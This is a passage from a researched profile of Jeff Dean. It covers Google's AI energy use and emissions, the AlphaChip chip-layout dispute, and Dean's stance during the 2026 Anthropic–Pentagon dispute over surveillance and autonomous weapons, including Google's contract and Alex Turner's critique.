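In July 2024, soon after Google reported a sharp rise in emissions, Dean had argued at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference that people were confusing the growth of AI with the growth of data centres as a whole. He said AI accounted for a small part of data centres' energy use, though it was growing fast.

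This was fair at the time. Patterson had put machine learning at 10–15% of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021, and the International Energy Agency put AI at 15% of the electricity used by data centres worldwide in 2024. But the second half of Dean's remark soon became more important than the first. De Vries-Gao calculated that AI could approach half of data centre demand by the end of 2025.

Google's own explanation has changed too. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, wrote as the company's chief sustainability officer that its AI building programme was "accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing". The results for 2025 were mixed:

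- Electricity demand rose 37% in a year, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).
- Total emissions rose 18%, the largest annual increase Google has reported. They were 82% above 2019, by the count in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*, although Google had pledged to halve them by 2030.
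- Emissions from Google's own operations fell 2% by market-based accounting, but those of its suppliers rose 25%, largely because of the hardware it was buying for AI.
- Water consumption rose 34%, to 10.9 billion gallons.

Google's data centres used 42 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, nearly 12 more than the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). A billion prompts a day, each using the median amount of energy, would use 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or about 0.2% of that total. Even if the true average were 3.4 times the median, the share would still be under 1%. The growth must have come mostly from work other than answering these prompts, such as training, video, AI in search and services for cloud customers. Google does not publish how much electricity each of these uses.

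Dean's post was good evidence that an ordinary Gemini question uses too little electricity for the person asking to worry about. The post didn't show whether the total climate impact of Google's AI was falling, and the company's reports since then suggest that it wasn't.

### AlphaChip

Dean's longest-running technical dispute was about the design of chips, including TPUs, which he was still promoting on X in April 2026. Before engineers can wire up a chip, they must decide where to place its large blocks, many of which are memory. In a 2021 paper in Nature, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, including Dean, described software that learns to do this by trial and error. It places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score, which is better if the wires are short and the layout is not too crowded.

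Google's researchers wrote that their method, later named AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce chip layouts at least as good as those of human experts in power use, speed and area. Google had used it on a forthcoming TPU. The method was supposed to improve with experience, so the team first trained it on other chip layouts, a step called pre-training.

In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce the results with the code Google had released, filling in the missing parts themselves. They found that the method generally did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Nature added a warning to the 2021 paper. In September 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors.

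Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered Cheng's San Diego team in November 2024 with "That Chip Has Sailed". They wrote that the team had done no pre-training and had used one-twentieth as many experience collectors (the programs that try out layouts for the system to learn from) and half as many GPUs (the processors that do the learning). Dean promoted the reply on X, where he called the scepticism unfounded and blamed much of it on the 2023 study.

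These are serious objections. A test without pre-training can't refute a claim about a system that learns from earlier chips, and a system that learns by trial and error will usually do worse with fewer trials. But the San Diego team had some excuse for skipping pre-training. According to notes already published with Google's code, training from scratch matched the paper's results on one public design. Google had pre-trained its own version on confidential TPU layouts and didn't release a pre-trained model until 2024, the year after the study.

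Critics asked Google for results on public benchmarks, which are chip designs that anyone can use to compare methods. Dean and his co-authors pointed to Google's use of AlphaChip in several generations of TPUs. That is good evidence that the layouts work, since a company is unlikely to risk an expensive chip on a method that failed. But it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't see how other software would have laid out the same blocks.

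The dispute appears unresolved in 2026. Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate chip design, and investors valued it at $4 billion in January. A trial on public designs, with full pre-training and as much computing power as Google used, would answer both sides' objections, but Google does not seem to have published one.

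## Surveillance, weapons and AI risk

Dean's posts about energy and chip design defended Google's work. In February 2026 he posted against using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Google was close to a contract with the US Department of Defense that would only loosely restrict either use.

### The Pentagon's demand

The dispute began with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude was the first AI model the US military allowed to handle its classified data. Anthropic's contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful use".

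On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday evening to agree. Common Dreams' *Anthropic CEO 'Cannot in Good Conscience Accede' to Pentagon's AI Demand* reported that Hegseth threatened either to end the contract and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply what the military wanted.

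Amodei refused on the Thursday and gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that today's AI was too unreliable to run weapons without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

Hours before that refusal, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had posted on X that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. He said the Pentagon objected only to a company dictating how it made operational decisions.

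Both sides opposed "mass surveillance", but they had not agreed on what it included. beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* quotes an argument from Just Security, a legal website, that a contract for "all lawful use" permits the analysis of purchased records if the law does not treat it as surveillance. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and within days added a limit on domestic surveillance using commercially obtained data, according to Palazzolo, in *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action*.

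### Dean's posts

Dean posted on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, according to AIDIRECTORY's *Google DeepMind scientist backs Anthropic limits in Pentagon dispute* (2026). He was responding to Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed* quotes Barak as calling government use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans "the last thing I want".

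Dean agreed. "Mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment and has a chilling effect on freedom of ..." he wrote. "Surveillance systems are prone to misuse for political or discriminatory purposes."

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Dean's first point did not settle the dispute, because the Pentagon also considered mass surveillance illegal and Dean did not say whether purchased records counted. His point about misuse was harder for the Pentagon to answer, because a government can also misuse a lawful system.

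In a second post, apparently a reply to the health policy specialist Topher Spiro, Dean said his position on weapons had not changed since he signed a pledge in 2018. He said people should not let a machine decide to take a human life.

More than 2,400 people and 150 organisations signed that pledge, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). They promised not to take part in or support the building, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick out and kill a person without a human making the decision. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg signed as individuals. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists Dean among the Google employees who signed an earlier open letter, in 2015, calling for a treaty to ban such weapons.

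Dean was more clearly speaking for himself here than in any launch thread. Google did not comment publicly on Anthropic's dispute, and Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* (2026) reported that Google was close to a defence agreement of its own. But people paid attention to Dean's opinion because of his job. More than 100 Google employees working on AI wrote to him that week, asking him to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed the same two lines.

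Parnell's statement was a reply on X to a "Google scientist" whom Common Dreams did not name. The scientist may have been Dean, but other Google researchers were also posting about the dispute.

### The amicus brief

After Amodei's refusal, the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously given only to foreign companies. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief, which outsiders use to advise a court.

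The employees argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that they said they had signed in a personal capacity, much as Dean's profile described his opinions as his own. Signing was still a bigger step than posting, because Dean was now supporting a competitor in court against a government that his employer wanted as a customer.

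Google did not file a brief, although Microsoft did. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had sent several memos to Google's lawyers urging them to file one. He had also asked Dean to sign the employees' brief.

On 18 March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had declined to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage with AI, after staff protests in 2018. A former official told the newspaper that the Google signatures on the brief had added to the concern that the company might agree to a deal and then back out.

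Those officials drew conclusions about Google from a document its employees had signed as individuals. The report doesn't show how much Dean's signature mattered, since other Google researchers also signed and the memory of Maven was already a problem. Any hesitation was brief, because Google had its contract less than six weeks later.

### Google's principles and its contract

In 2018 Dean's pledge and Google's policy had been fairly close. After the Maven protests, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms and weapons whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. Kelleher (2018) noted that both phrases were vague, and that Google still planned to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

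Google removed both bans on 4 February 2025. In the blog post announcing the change, Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead AI development, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the new principles, quoted in a letter from Senator Markey's office, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". That is hard to accept, because a promise to weigh each case carefully is weaker than a list of things the company will not do.

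Google already had a Pentagon contract from July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had signed similar ones. On 27 April 2026 news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes two important parts of the agreement:

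- Google does not intend the models for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon "should not" use them for either "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- The agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation, while "shall not" would have. He also thought the contract appeared to require Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use. Common Dreams cited a more reassuring Reuters account, in which the agreement included safety filters and did not allow the Pentagon to use the models to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The wording that Transformer quotes supports Bullock's reading better, but the public has seen only extracts.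 The Intercept had sued the government to obtain Google's classified contract and was still waiting for it in September 2026.

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge that Dean signed, 2018 | No participation or support | Not covered |
| Google's principles, 2018 | No AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people | None that violates international norms |
| Google's principles, 2025 | No specific ban | No specific ban |
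| Dean's posts, February 2026 | Stands by the pledge | Mass surveillance is unconstitutional |
| Google's contract, April 2026 | "Should not" be used without human oversight, but Google has no veto | The same |

Dean's stated position on weapons had not changed in eight years, although Google's policy had changed considerably. He did not comment publicly on the contract. Transformer noted that he and Pichai both posted that day to celebrate the 20th anniversary of Google Translate. His silence doesn't show whether he had objected within the company. However, anyone relying only on his X account would have learned that he opposed mass surveillance, but not that Google had just accepted the terms Anthropic refused.

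Over 600 Google employees had asked Pichai to reject all classified work. Fortune (2026) compared their protest with the one over Maven, which had succeeded, but this time Google kept the contract. In May, the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including Google, would put AI on its classified networks. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

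### Turner's criticism

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June because of the contract and published a long essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, on 15 July. The essay is one participant's account, and Turner had campaigned against the contract for months. He criticises Dean in it but also gives him credit for what he did.

Turner first approached Dean on 9 February about Google's sales of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. Federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis in January, and Dean had posted that the killing of one of them, Alex Pretti, was "absolutely shameful". Dean suggested that Turner email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them answered, and Dean then agreed to have lunch with Turner.

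By the time they met for lunch on 17 March, Turner had written a 25-page proposal for government contracts. It combined binding limits on use with a review body chosen by the chief scientist. Google could overrule the body but would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner suggested that Dean lead it, and writes that Dean did not take up the idea. Turner does not disclose what else they discussed. He later sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff did an initial review, but the senior staff never answered Turner.

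His case against Dean, which he also makes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, has three steps:

1. Dean had promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. Building models for a military that wants such weapons, under a contract without binding limits, amounts to supporting them.
3. Dean was so important to Gemini that a threat to resign could have stopped the contract, so he should have made one.

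The second step is the most open to dispute. Google sells a general-purpose model, and the Pentagon might never use it in an autonomous weapon. A signatory of the pledge could reasonably distinguish helping to build a weapon from working for a company that cannot veto one. Turner answers that Google gave up the power to find out or refuse, and cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. This is a strong objection to the contract, but it less clearly makes every senior employee who stayed a supporter of autonomous weapons, because the pledge does not say how far down the supply chain "support" extends.

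The third step depends on events that outsiders can't check. Turner says he is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But Pichai could have refused despite such a threat, particularly since the Pentagon was punishing the one company that had held out. Dean could also have argued against the contract without threatening anything. Turner's guess is plausible, since Dean was still at Google months later, but the contract's weak terms are only indirect evidence for it.

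Turner accepts that the Pentagon would probably have rejected his proposal. He argues that Google could then have walked away, and that if a company like Google had joined Anthropic in its defiance, a meek industry would have become more independent. Since the other companies were willing to sign, the military would probably have got its AI anyway, though perhaps not from Google.

There is also a case for staying. Hassabis told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" to help decide safety questions. Someone who resigns makes the point once and loses any say in later decisions. Google's reviewers seem to have had some influence, since Turner acknowledges that the company stopped bidding for one military drone contract. But he asks what that influence was worth if it could not secure a single binding term in the most important contract. Staying is easier to defend when people can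 point to something they changed, and Dean has not said in public what he did about the contract.

Other employees left. Collins (2026) reported in *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned over the military contracts.

Dean does not appear to have replied to Turner in public. He announced his own departure from Google three weeks after the essay came out. Turner then added a note praising him for honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected the decision to the contract. Dean's stated reason, the freedom to put other things ahead of financial interest, could include turning down military work. But Google is backing his new company, which makes a protest resignation less likely.

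### Wider AI risk

Dean's posts on weapons and surveillance were about what governments might do with AI. Many researchers also worry that people could lose control of very capable systems, and three public statements have dealt with the dangers of advanced AI more broadly:

- In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- In May 2023 a one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.
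- In July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

Dean is not known to have posted about any of the three or signed any of them. That doesn't establish his views, because although he signed statements about autonomous weapons, people decline to sign letters for many reasons, including the wording, the timing and their employer. Digg's breakdown of his posts has no risk category, but that doesn't establish his views either.

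The best evidence of his general outlook is "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives", a 2024 paper he wrote with Patterson and seven others. They write that AI could bring great benefits or serious harm, and warn that the field may split between people who want to leave AI alone and people who want governments to overregulate it. They argue for a middle course, in which those who build AI deliberately work for the common good, and propose 18 research milestones. They also write that practical AI is still at an early stage, so there is time to steer it.

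That emphasis is more optimistic than the extinction statement's, but someone could want AI research to concentrate on public benefits and also think that extinction is a real danger. The paper therefore doesn't show whether Dean would agree with the statement.

Hassabis and Legg have been more explicit. Both signed the extinction statement, and in 2011 Legg had already called AI his number one risk for the century. Nolan reported that in August 2026 Hassabis told staff that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was close. He said that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity.

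Dean, Hassabis and Legg had all signed the same weapons pledge, but by Turner's account Dean was the only Google executive who took a public stand during the dispute with the Pentagon.
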